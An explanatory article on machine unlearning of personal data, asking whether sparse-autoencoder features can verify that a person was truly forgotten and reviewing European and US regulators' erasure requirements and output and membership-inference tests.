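# Can person-specific internal features verify that personal data was truly unlearned?

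## What does it mean for a model to unlearn a person?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model to remove the influence or knowledge of chosen data. Since about 2016, engineers and policymakers have seen it as a way to honour the right to erasure in European data protection law, because a company that has trained a model on someone's data cannot meet an erasure request just by deleting a file. Some researchers now propose finding internal units that respond to one person, using those units to remove the person's information, and treating the units' later inactivity as evidence that the information is gone. The strength of that evidence depends on what "gone" means, and people use the word for several different aims.

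### From the stored record to the weights

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) motivates its work with the case of a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. An invented example is Nora Velde, a retired botanist in Ghent who once wrote a guide to mosses. She finds that a chatbot answers questions about her correctly, and she asks the company behind it to erase her data.

An engineer can search the company's training corpus for Velde's name and delete her article, but the model will go on answering exactly as before. During training, the company ran text through the network in batches and, after each batch, adjusted billions of numbers (the weights) so that the network predicted the next word a little better. Velde's article contributed to a few of those adjustments. Later text changed the same weights again, and there is no record of which ones changed because of her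 article. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) concludes that nobody can cleanly find and delete one training example in a model's weights. The company can remove the article from the corpus and train a new model from scratch, but this is often too expensive for today's largest models.

Even deleting a person's data from the corpus requires deciding which data count as theirs. Bogen and colleagues ask what an image company should do with family photographs in which the person requesting deletion appears beside others or in the background. Text raises the same problem. In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) treat every training text that contains a person's name as that person's data. They acknowledge that this misses texts that refer to the person only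 implicitly. For example, a web page about "the woman who wrote the moss guide" would stay in the corpus.

### Three goals that come apart

Velde might want the company to remove the influence of certain records. Researchers call those records the forget set and the rest of the training data the retain set. The company has met this goal when the model is as it would have been if it had never been trained on the forget set.

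She might instead want the model to hold no knowledge about her, whatever its source. Yamashita and colleagues call this entity unlearning, and it is probably closer to what most people mean when they ask a company to forget them.

Or she might settle for the chatbot not repeating the information. This is called suppression, where the model stops expressing something it still holds internally. According to the survey *SoK* (2025), developers can suppress information at the prompt, in the hidden layers or at the output probabilities. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) shows why suppression can look convincing. A developer can make the last stage of a language model, which turns internal states into words, insensitive to a fact that the earlier layers still encode.

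This difference matters in a complaint that noyb (2025), a privacy organisation in Vienna, made to Norway's data protection authority after ChatGPT produced a false story that a Norwegian man had murdered two of his children. According to Irish Legal News' *GDPR complaint after ChatGPT accuses man of murdering children*, OpenAI had earlier told noyb that it could not correct or erase false information, though it could "block" data on certain prompts. Removing records from the corpus would hardly have helped the man either, since the model had made the story up and presumably no document there contained it.

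For true facts, the goals diverge because people's data overlap. Bogen and colleagues imagine a company that retrains its model without one person's records, on a corpus that still describes many similar people. A user enters the person's address and demographic details and asks about their health. Although the removed records no longer influence the model, it generalises from the similar people and gives a sensitive answer that may well be right. Whether this counts as a failure depends on the person's complaint. If they objected to the use of their records without consent, Bogen and colleagues think that an inference from other people's properly obtained data may not be a problem.

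Sometimes a removed fact can be deduced from the facts a model retains, without guessing. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the invented example that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If a model loses this fact but retains the facts that Xavier Ross is Wyatt's father and Camila's husband, the lost fact can still be deduced. Wu and colleagues taught four language models about a fictitious population of 100 people and then applied four common unlearning methods. The methods could remove a target fact, but they either left it deducible from what remained or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts, even for a single target.

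Larger and newer models show the same trade-off. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested unlearning on facts about Harry Potter characters in Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. It scored how far unlearning had weakened the chains of supporting facts, from 0 (untouched) to 1 (every chain broken). With one widely used method on Gemma, removing only the target facts scored 0.387. Removing the supporting facts as well raised the score to 0.999, but the share of neighbouring facts on which the model still gave its old answer fell from 0.926 to 0.196. A compromise that cut each chain at the link whose removal did the least damage scored 0.583 and kept that share at 0.844. Qwen suffered less damage. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, the 100 facts with the most supporting chains, and a retired botanist like Velde has fewer. But some of the supporting facts about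 Velde are also about her relatives and colleagues, who have not asked for any data to be erased.

### The retrained reference model

Researchers can define the removal of influence exactly, which is an advantage over the other two goals. They compare the unlearned model with a retrained reference model, which is trained from scratch in the same way but without the forget set. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, ran a competition based on this comparison. In its scenario, a company's network estimates people's ages from photographs of their faces, and some of those people later ask the company to delete their data.

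The comparison has to be between distributions rather than between two single models. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so two runs on identical data end in slightly different places. Triantafillou and colleagues therefore call an unlearning procedure (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] + δ

Pr[U(A(D), S, D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D∖S) ∈ R] + δ

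Here D is the full training data, S the forget set, and D∖S the retain set. A is the training procedure, so A(D) is the original model and A(D∖S) the retrained reference. U is the unlearning procedure, which takes the original model and the data and returns the unlearned model. R is any set of models, such as all those that answer "Ghent" when asked where Nora Velde lives. Pr is the probability over the random choices in training and unlearning. ε (epsilon) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ (delta) allows a small additional difference. If both are zero, the distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact.

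Suppose that 20% of retrained models answer "Ghent", because the corpus mentions other Belgian botanists who live there. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the share of unlearned models that give the same answer must lie between about 18.0% and 22.2%. An unlearned model that never answers "Ghent", or refuses every question that contains Velde's name, fails this standard because some models retrained without her data do give that answer. The retrained reference therefore does not require a model to be silent about a person, which matters for any attempt to use silent features as proof of unlearning.

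The definition also limits how well any test can tell an unlearned model from a retrained one. Suppose an investigator examines one model at a time and mistakes 5% of retrained models for unlearned ones. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the investigator can correctly identify at most about 5.5% of unlearned models, which is barely better than chance. With ε = 3, the limit rises to about 95%, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

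Triantafillou and colleagues fix one dataset and one forget set in advance. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) uses a stricter version, in which the bound must hold for every possible forget set. A company that cannot know who will next ask it to delete their data needs the stricter version.

Bogen and colleagues criticize the use of a retrained model as the reference. They put "gold standard" in quotation marks throughout, because retraining acts only on records that somebody has identified and guarantees nothing about outputs. Procedures that take less compute than retraining may also fail to approximate the reference model reliably. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers unlearned one phrasing of an unsafe answer in models that differed in the order of their training.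 Under two of the six orders, a paraphrase of the answer also became unlikely, while under the other four only the targeted phrasing did. If the result of unlearning depends on how the model reached its present weights, a procedure that uses only those weights lacks some of the information it needs to match retraining.

### Activations and sparse autoencoders

Methods based on features start from a model's activations. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers called its activation. The list has 768 numbers in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and 2,048 in Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, two of the models studied in *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (Hatua, Cano and Subudhi, 2026). The individual numbers are often hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites the whole list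 as a weighted sum of a few fixed directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and its strength varies with the input.

In the simple form that Hatua and colleagues use, an encoder turns the activation h into a code z, and a decoder turns the code back into an approximation ĥ:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z

W_enc and W_dec are tables of numbers that the SAE learns, b_enc is a learned offset, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The code has one entry per feature and is longer than the activation, by a factor of between 2 and 85 in these experiments. Training minimises the average of

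‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the strengths in the code, weighted by λ. Because each active feature adds to the loss, the SAE learns to keep most features at zero.

Suppose a layer's activation has only two numbers, and an SAE has learned three features for it: one for Nora Velde, one for botany and one for football. The encoder measures how far the activation points along each feature's direction and subtracts 0.1. On a sentence about Velde's moss guide, the activation is (3.0, 1.0).

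| Feature | Direction | Encoder value before ReLU | Code | Code with Velde's feature suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora Velde | (1, 0) | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 |
| Botany | (0, 1) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Football | (−0.6, −0.8) | −2.7 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results, which gives (2.9, 0.9). The reconstruction loss is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With λ = 0.01, the sparsity penalty is 0.01 × 3.8 = 0.038.

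Suppressing a feature means lowering its strength in the code before the decoder runs. With Velde's feature at zero, the decoder returns (0, 0.9), and the later layers receive an activation that contains botany but not Velde. Hatua and colleagues suppress features in this way for invented authors. They rank features by how much more strongly each responds to the target author than to the others, then scale down the top 50 to 500, with the largest reductions at the top of the list. The top feature keeps about 2% of its strength, so 2.9 would become 0.05, while the last keeps all of it. Their need for a list suggests that one person may not correspond to one feature, since an SAE can split a concept among several.

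Suppressing a feature leaves the language model's weights unchanged, and the model can produce information about the author again once the SAE is removed. The method therefore falls under suppression among the three goals, even though it acts inside the model.

The toy example also shows that a feature reading of zero can mislead, because it depends on the encoder's threshold as well as on the model. Suppose an engineer changes the model's weights until the sentence about the moss guide produces the activation (0.1, 1.0). The encoder subtracts its threshold of 0.1 from the first coordinate, so Velde's feature reads exactly zero. But the activation still points slightly in her direction, and a later layer could in principle amplify what is left.

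### Two test beds

Most of the evidence on unlearning people comes from two benchmarks. Maini and colleagues built one of them, TOFU, from 200 invented authors with 20 question-answer pairs each. Experimenters fine-tune a model on all the pairs (that is, train it further on this small dataset), then apply an unlearning method to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the fine-tuning data is the model's only source of information about them. Experimenters can also produce the retrained reference easily, by repeating the fine-tuning without the forget set. None of the methods that Maini and colleagues first tried came close to matching this reference. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for language models.

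*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 real people, chosen from the most famous on Wikipedia because language models already learned about them in their original training. The unlearning method receives a name and a model but no forget set or retain set, because what a model has learned about a celebrity may come from many texts that nobody can trace. The benchmark has 13,131 questions about these people, more than half of them adversarial questions meant to elicit information the model appears to have lost. Another 11,379 questions cover closely related subjects, which the model should still be able to answer. *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used the benchmark without any fine-tuning beforehand, on the grounds that injecting the facts would defeat the benchmark's purpose.

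RWKU offers no retrained reference, so it can measure lost knowledge and collateral damage but not whether the data's influence was removed. Neither benchmark closely matches Nora Velde's case, so results on either need some care when applied to her. Maini and colleagues expect erasure requests to concern people who appear rarely in the training data, and RWKU's celebrities are unlikely to be among them. The author profiles in TOFU are obscure enough, but the model learns them through concentrated fine-tuning on twenty questions per author, rather than from a single mention among trillions of words.

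### Targeting, verifying and certifying

Targeting means using a person-specific feature, one that responds to one individual and little else, only to decide where to intervene. Hatua and colleagues do this by scaling features down. Yamashita and colleagues use features to guide changes to the weights, although their features distinguish known names from unknown ones in general rather than identifying any one person. Targeting requires little of the features, because if they are poorly chosen, the unlearning works badly and other tests can reveal it.

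Verification requires more, because the feature readings are themselves the evidence that unlearning occurred. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) divides such evidence into behavioural, drawn from a model's responses to inputs, and parametric, drawn from its weights. Feature readings fall somewhere between the two, since they come from internal activity on chosen inputs. They can expose a failure to unlearn. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) took image classifiers that had supposedly unlearned a category, found the SAE features for that category and turned them back up. For most of the 12 unlearning methods tested, the classifiers recognised the category again.

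Inferring successful unlearning from low feature activations is much harder, and it becomes circular if the unlearning procedure targeted those same features. Hatua and colleagues' procedure lowers the activations of the selected features, so measuring them again afterward provides no new information. An independent check would need features, or some other probe, that the removal step did not use.

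Certifying unlearning means giving a guarantee with stated assumptions and error bounds, such as a value of ε that holds against every possible test, including those nobody has thought of. Passing any number of tests does not establish such a guarantee. In an audit, Sarmasarkar and colleagues repeatedly train a model on a random half of some candidate batches of data, unlearn that half, and then try to tell from the resulting model which batches were in it. The better their guesses, the higher the lower bound they can place on ε. Methods backed by a mathematical proof produced very small bounds. Common methods without one, such as fine-tuning on the retain set, often produced bounds above 50. Since e^50 is about 5 × 10²¹, an ε that large guarantees practically nothing. Even when the lower bound is small, the true ε may be larger. An upper bound requires a proof about the algorithm, which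 reading features after unlearning cannot provide. Hatua and colleagues write that their own method should not be presented as certified deletion, because the information stays in the model and other ways of extracting it may still succeed.

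## What do data protection regulators require to be erased?

European law gives Nora Velde a right to have her personal data erased and requires the company behind the chatbot to show that it has complied. But legislators wrote the law with databases in mind, and it does not define erasure or provide a test for whether erasure has worked. Regulators have had to decide whether a model's weights contain personal data, and they have not all agreed.

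### Who can demand erasure, and when

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018. Article 17, the "right to erasure" or "right to be forgotten", lets a person require a controller to erase their personal data "without undue delay" if any of several grounds applies. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which in Velde's case is the chatbot company.

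*The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists the main grounds for erasure. People can have their data erased if the organisation no longer needs it for its original purpose or has processed it unlawfully. The right also applies if they withdraw consent and no other legal basis exists, or if they object and the organisation has no overriding reason to continue. Article 17 also covers data that the organisation has a legal duty to erase and data that online services collected from children.

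Velde's best ground for erasure is probably objection. Companies that scrape the web rarely have consent, so they usually rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that lets an organisation process data for its own purposes unless the person's interests outweigh them. Article 21 lets anyone object to such processing for reasons specific to their situation, and the company must then stop unless it can demonstrate compelling grounds to continue.

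The company can refuse Velde's erasure request if it needs the data to exercise freedom of expression and information, to meet a legal obligation or carry out a public task, to protect public health, or to pursue or defend legal claims. It can also refuse if erasure would seriously impair archiving in the public interest, research or statistics. A newspaper that once reviewed the moss guide could plausibly rely on freedom of expression, but a chatbot company has a weaker case, at least for someone as obscure as Velde.

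The company has one month to tell her what it has done, and can take two more if requests are complex or numerous. That is easily enough time to delete an article from a corpus, but usually not to retrain a large model for one person. Under Article 19, the company must also notify everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If weights count as personal data, a company that released an open-weight model could have to notify everyone who has downloaded it.

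Article 5(2) requires the controller to follow the regulation's principles and to be able to demonstrate that it does. Velde therefore does not have to prove that the model still holds her address.

### When information counts as personal

The GDPR covers only information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory passages at the front of the regulation, whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the controller or someone else is reasonably likely to use, given their cost, the time they take and the available technology. If nobody could reasonably get anything about Velde out of a model, the company has nothing to erase from the model, although its corpus may still contain her article.

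The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which is made up of the national regulators, interprets this test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), adopted in July. The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero. It can be insignificant because identification is impossible, because it takes disproportionate effort, or because the law effectively prevents it. A contractual ban does not count as a legal prohibition, and the EDPB cautions against assuming that nobody would be motivated to identify people.

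Anonymous data become personal again once the risk of re-identification is no longer insignificant, and the EDPB expects AI agents to make re-identification easier.

The same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, as the EU's Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. A company that keeps its training corpus may be able to link a model's output to Velde when an outsider cannot. But under EDPB guidance, data that would otherwise be anonymous for a company become indirectly personal for it if the company is reasonably likely to pass them to someone who may be able to identify the person.

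The European Commission took a narrower view in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025. Under its draft, information would not become personal for an organisation merely because a later recipient could identify someone. In February 2026, the EDPB and the EU institutions' data protection supervisor urged legislators to reject that change. The two positions could lead to opposite results for a developer that releases its model's weights.

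### Do model weights contain personal data?

In a July 2024 discussion paper, the Hamburg data protection authority argued that large language models do not contain personal data. Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, so "Velde" might become "Vel" and "de". Training then adjusts weights that capture how tokens tend to occur together across the whole corpus. In the authority's view, neither a token nor a weight refers to any individual. It contrasted them with identifiers such as IP addresses, which can count as personal data because they lead to a particular person.

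Hamburg's regulators acknowledged that models sometimes reproduce their training data. But they argued that extracting the data may take disproportionate effort, and that a correct answer does not prove the model stored that answer, because the model generates each one afresh. On this view, Velde can exercise her rights over what people type into the chatbot and what it outputs, but not over the model itself. Training the model unlawfully would also not make it unlawful to use.

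Jensen (2025), in *Data Subject Rights and Machine Learning Models*, a set of slides for a webinar of the EU's cybersecurity agency, uses the number 3 to illustrate the distinction between data and information. The number alone is not about anyone, but in a sentence about how many children Jensen has, it becomes information about a person. A single weight is like the number alone, and the dispute is over whether the rest of the network provides the context that makes it information about a person.

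In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which answered questions from the Irish regulator, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) wrote that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. The parameters may look nothing like the original text, but information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. The EDPB concluded that regulators cannot assume that every model trained on personal data is anonymous, and must assess each one.

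This seems the stronger position. A compressed file also contains no readable fragment about Velde, but we would not call it anonymous if ordinary software could restore her article. Hamburg can answer that the software restores the file exactly, while a prompt recovers facts from a model only sometimes and mixes them with invented ones. But how reliably someone can get the data out varies with the model and the person, so this difference does not support a general rule that weights contain no personal data.

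Two courts considered a similar question under copyright law in November 2025. The High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an "infringing copy" of Getty Images' photographs because the model did not store them. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics because simple prompts made them reproduce the lyrics. It did not matter, the court held, that the copies took the form of numerical parameters. Neither ruling decides what counts as personal data, but the courts considered different models and different evidence of memorisation, which fits the EDPB's preference for case-by-case assessment.

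### How unlikely must extraction be?

The EDPB opinion allows a company to call its model anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it is insignificant for every person in the training data. This must hold both for extracting data directly from the model, with little or no use of its ordinary interface, and for obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Each likelihood depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use, so a model that anyone can download may need more testing than one that only the company's employees can access.

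The EDPB considers that a model cannot be anonymous if its developer designed it to provide personal data it was trained on, for instance by answering questions about a specific person. It is unclear how this applies to a general chatbot. Nobody built it to answer questions about Velde, but users expect it to answer questions about politicians and actors.

For other models, the company has to persuade the regulator. The EDPB suggests examining how the company chose and filtered its sources, whether it used privacy-preserving training such as differential privacy (which mathematically limits the effect of any one record), and how the model stood up to attacks. Its examples of attacks include:

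- membership and attribute inference, which try to establish whether someone's record was in the training data or what it contained;
- regurgitation, in which the model repeats training text;
- exfiltration, model inversion and reconstruction, which try to recover training data.

The company should also record who tested the model, when, how and with what results, as well as the ratio of training data to model parameters. The opinion's list is not exhaustive, and no single item is decisive. The opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", such as a maximum success rate for an attack.

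According to the EDPB, passing a test against a well-known attack is evidence of resistance to that attack only. If a regulator cannot confirm from the documents that the company took effective measures, it may find a breach of the accountability duty without first extracting anyone's data.

However, the opinion is about whether a whole model is anonymous, while Velde's request is about one person. Even if a company removed everything about her, the model could still contain other people's data, so a favourable finding about her would not make it anonymous. The EDPB's July 2026 draft expressly leaves aside how to interpret legal provisions that require the erasure of original data. A company answering an erasure request can use the extraction test, but no regulator has promised that passing it will be enough.

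### Comparing models with and without a person's records

The same draft comes closer than the opinion to a technical test for one individual. It addresses the problem, raised in the previous section, that a model may answer correctly about someone by generalising from other people. The EDPB treats an inference as a problem for anonymity if it concerns a single identifiable person, could affect that person's rights and interests, and depends on their data rather than on general knowledge.

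To establish whether the inference depends on the person's records, the EDPB would ideally have the company trace how the inference arises. If the processing is too opaque to trace, the company can apply the same procedure, A, to the original dataset, D, and to D′, the dataset without the person's records. It then compares the two supposedly anonymous results, which the EDPB writes as A(D) and A(D′). If the inference works only with A(D), it relies on the person's records. If the company has already deleted the original data, it can try to show that general knowledge would have supported the same inference.

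If A is a model's training procedure, A(D′) is the retrained reference model. In the earlier example, models trained on Velde's article answer "Ghent" 90% of the time, and models trained without it do so 20% of the time. The difference shows that the original model relies on her data. If an unlearning method lowers the figure to 20%, this particular inference no longer seems to depend on her article. The EDPB does not propose the comparison as a test of unlearning, but the same reasoning applies directly to it.

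The legal version is looser than the (ε, δ) definition because it concerns only particular inferences about a person. The EDPB also sets no numerical tolerance. In a footnote, it asks for a "significantly different" belief about the person, one that could change how somebody acts, so a change from 20% to 21% would presumably not matter.

The comparison also depends on finding all of the person's records, because any page the company's search misses stays in D′, and both models may learn from it. The comparison also requires the retraining that unlearning is supposed to avoid, although a company might run it on smaller models.

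The EDPB's preferred route is tracing, which is also the most obvious use for evidence from inside a model. The draft gives no method for tracing, and whether person-specific features could meet such a standard depends on how well they isolate a person.

### Retraining, future exclusion and output filters

France's regulator, the CNIL, gave the most practical advice on individual requests in guidance published in February 2025. It recommends that the developer of a generative model check what the model has memorised about a person by testing it with carefully chosen prompts. If the developer still has the training data, it should delete the person's records and consider retraining, unless the burden would be disproportionate. The CNIL takes into account the sensitivity of the data and the risk of disclosing them. A developer can also retrain periodically to handle many requests at once.

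Where retraining would be disproportionate, the CNIL accepts output filters, provided the developer can show that they are effective and robust. It prefers general rules that stop a model from giving out personal data, rather than a blacklist of people who have complained. Velde's case shows why, since a filter that matches her name will miss a description of her, and the blacklist is itself another record of her personal data.

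Some practitioners think retraining is usually the wrong response to a single erasure request. *Why erasure requests don’t require model retraining*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends dropping the person's record from every future training run instead. This is practical and easy for the company to document, but it leaves the current model unchanged, and the article acknowledges that the position hasn't been tested in enforcement.

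The EDPB itself doubts that better options exist yet. It adopted its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) on the same day as the anonymisation draft, and consulted on them until 30 October 2026. PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* (2026) quotes a passage acknowledging that personal data "cannot be easily deleted" from a trained model. The EDPB counts this against developers when it weighs their interests against those of the people concerned. It also lists safeguards that can count in developers' favour, such as letting people opt out and limiting memorisation and regurgitation. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, developers should offer the opt-out before they collect the data, which does not help Velde, who found out about the scraping from the chatbot.

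The draft is more specific about sensitive data, such as information on health or political opinions, that scrapers collect by accident. Under the draft, as PPC Land describes it, developers should filter out such data before collection and delete any they still collect, including when the person asks. During development they should apply output filters and test whether anyone can extract the data. After release they should monitor the model's output and strengthen the filters if sensitive data appear. The EDPB mentions machine unlearning only as a possible future alternative to retraining.

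The EDPB relies on *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment about search engines, to justify some flexibility for accidental collection. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, objects that a search engine can remove a result for one person and others can verify the removal, while a model's developer can only hide information that remains in the weights. It concludes that filters should not improve a developer's position in the balancing test, because they leave the interference with the person's rights unchanged.

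Delisting is itself a kind of output filter. When a search engine removes a result for a person's name, the page stays online and other search terms may still lead to it. Filters also reduce one harm, because fewer people see the information. The objection is stronger about verification, because Velde can check a delisting by searching for her name, but nobody can try every prompt that might reveal her address.

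EDPB opinion 28/2024 recognises that measures applied to a model's output may make queries less likely to reveal personal data without affecting direct extraction from the model. It therefore requires regulators to consider direct access as well. An output filter alone is weak evidence for a model whose weights are public, but stronger evidence when the developer keeps the weights secure.

The Digital Omnibus would give filters firmer legal standing for sensitive data. Under the Commission's draft, a developer that finds such data in a dataset or model must remove it. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the developer must instead effectively prevent the model from using the data in its outputs or disclosing it to others.

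Unlearning that changes the weights may not satisfy the law either. Leiden Law Blog's *Erasing personal data in an AI era* doubts whether approximate methods would meet privacy laws that expect complete and permanent erasure. The answer may depend on whether courts read "erasure" as destroying every trace or as making identification sufficiently unlikely. Austria's regulator took the second approach to ordinary records in 2018, when it accepted anonymisation as a form of erasure.

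### How regulators have used their powers

European regulators can order much more than a filter. According to Odia Kagan of the law firm Fox Rothschild, the remedies for unlawful training in Opinion 28/2024 are fines, temporary limits on processing, deletion of particular people's data, and erasure of the whole dataset or the model itself. Regulators should weigh the gravity of the breach against the feasibility of the remedy, including the possibility of retraining. The EDPB considers that the GDPR would no longer apply to the operation of a model that its developer has made truly anonymous, even if the original training was unlawful.

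Courts have so far addressed training more than deletion. In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. In those interim proceedings, the court accepted that Meta could rely on legitimate interest, partly because users could object and Meta had taken steps to make the data less identifiable. The court did not need to decide how Meta could remove a person's data from a trained model.

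Regulators exert much of their influence through negotiation. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies for the whole EU, describes a voluntary process in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026). Companies consult the regulator before they launch a product, and it recommends changes. The report's observations on AI technologies have a separate heading for the right to object, but none for erasure.

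The UK kept Article 17 after leaving the EU. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that ten developers changed their data practices after the regulator, the ICO, intervened. The ICO has also set out expectations on people's data rights and on personal data in models (Jameson, *Mind the gap*). Negotiation can change products sooner than a lawsuit, but it leaves few public rulings on what proof of erasure would satisfy an authority.

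### California and the Federal Trade Commission

California's AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's consumer privacy law to clarify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". A developer in California cannot rely on Hamburg's argument that a network's weights are not information about anyone.

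AB 1008 would probably do little for someone like Velde, though. It excludes much publicly available information, which may well cover a Wikipedia article, and its deletion right applies only to information that a business collected from the consumer. Because the law refers to what a system can output, a company might also argue that a well-filtered system is no longer capable of producing the information, even though the weights have not changed.

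The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has instead ordered companies to delete entire models. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo storage app that misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The company had to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with users' biometric information, and confirm in a sworn statement that it had done so. In 2022 the FTC imposed a similar requirement on WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over data it had collected from children.

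These orders avoid the hardest technical problem, finding one person's influence in a model's weights, because they require deleting the whole model. But they are a sanction for misconduct and are much too drastic as a routine response to individual requests.

### The proof that each text requires

Regulators give companies considerable freedom in how to demonstrate compliance. When they name technical tests, they mostly mean attacks on the model or comparisons of what people can infer from it. None of the texts below specifies a test based on activations or features.

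| Text | Evidence of compliance | Technical test |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 5(2) and 17 | The controller must be able to demonstrate compliance | None |
| EDPB opinion, 2024 | Design records, risk assessments and test reports | Extraction and inference attacks, without pass marks |
| EDPB draft on anonymisation, 2026 | Proof that inferences do not rely on the person's data | Tracing, or comparison with and without the person's records |
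| EDPB draft on web scraping, 2026 | Filtering, deletion from datasets and monitoring | Extraction tests for sensitive data |
| CNIL guidance, 2025 | Retraining, or filters that the developer shows to be robust | Carefully chosen prompts about the person |
| California's AB 1008 | No separate standard of proof | None, though the definition turns on what a system can output |
| FTC order against Everalbum, 2021 | A sworn statement that the company deleted the models | None |

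## What can output tests and membership inference show?

Most of the technical tests that European regulators mention are output tests, which use only a model's answers or output probabilities, so the tester does not need to look inside the model. Nora Velde ran the simplest kind herself when she asked the chatbot about her life. The most demanding kind, membership inference, can require training hundreds of additional models.

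### Questions, prompts and probabilities

A company that says it has unlearned Velde's article could offer four kinds of output test as evidence.

| Test | What the tester does | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Asks where Nora Velde lives | The model does not give the answer to that question |
| Paraphrase | Asks in other words, or about "the woman who wrote the moss guide" | The model does not give the answer to any of the wordings tried |
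| Verbatim extraction | Enters the opening of her article and compares the model's continuation with the original | The model does not recite the article from that opening, though it may know the facts |
| Answer probability | Reads the probability that the model gives to "Ghent" | The model does not favour the true answer more than a retrained reference model does, on that prompt |

The first three tests can miss a lot if the tester looks only at the model's most likely answer. Suppose the correct answer is "Ghent", but the model gives "Antwerp" a probability of 35% and "Ghent" 30%. If the model always picks the most likely word, it will never answer "Ghent". But chatbots usually sample from these probabilities, so a user who asks ten times has a 97% chance of seeing "Ghent" at least once.

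*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) showed that the form of a test can greatly affect its result. The researchers trained language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on web text containing artificial biographies, such as one of Dora Sloan, a competitive diver born in Phoenix. They chose at random whether each biography appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. When they supplied most of a biography that had appeared 16 times and asked for a missing detail, an 8-billion-parameter model was right almost every time. Accuracy was much lower when they supplied only the name. A company that tests its model using only Velde's name could therefore underestimate what the model holds.

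Whether a test detects memorisation can also depend on the direction of the question. Wei and colleagues also inserted chat logs from users with distinct personas, including hobbies and jobs. Given a username and ten personas, the models chose the right persona about as often as by guessing. But given a persona and ten usernames, the larger model chose correctly up to 34% of the time for chats that had appeared 64 times. Wei and colleagues therefore treat their test results as lower bounds on what a model has memorised.

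Verbatim extraction is the least sensitive of the four tests. One of the larger models assigned measurably higher probability to Wikipedia passages that appeared four times in training, but a test for exact recitation detected nothing until they had appeared 16 times. Exact recitation is also a poor measure of knowledge. At high levels of repetition, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrased biographies answered name-only prompts more accurately than one trained on exact copies.

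### Membership inference as a hypothesis test

Membership inference tries to determine whether a record was in the training data, usually from the model's loss on the record's text. The loss is low when the model gives the text's actual words high probabilities. Training lowers the loss on the training data, so an unusually low loss suggests that the model was trained on the text.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as unusually low. A model may predict a routine encyclopedia entry well without having seen it, and predict an eccentric essay badly even after training on it. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, addressed this with the likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, which sets a separate standard for each record. To test for Velde's article, an investigator would:

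1. train many reference models on random samples of similar data, half of them with the article and half without it;
2. measure each reference model's loss on the article;
3. fit one bell curve to the losses of the models trained with the article and another to the losses of those trained without it;
4. measure the loss of the model under investigation and compare the heights of the two curves at that point.

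The result is a single ratio:

Λ = p(loss | trained with the article) / p(loss | trained without the article)

Here p is the height of the relevant curve. Carlini and colleagues attacked image classifiers and a language model, and rescaled the model's confidence so that bell curves fit it better. If the curves are accurate, no other test based on the same measurement can identify more training records at the same rate of false alarms.

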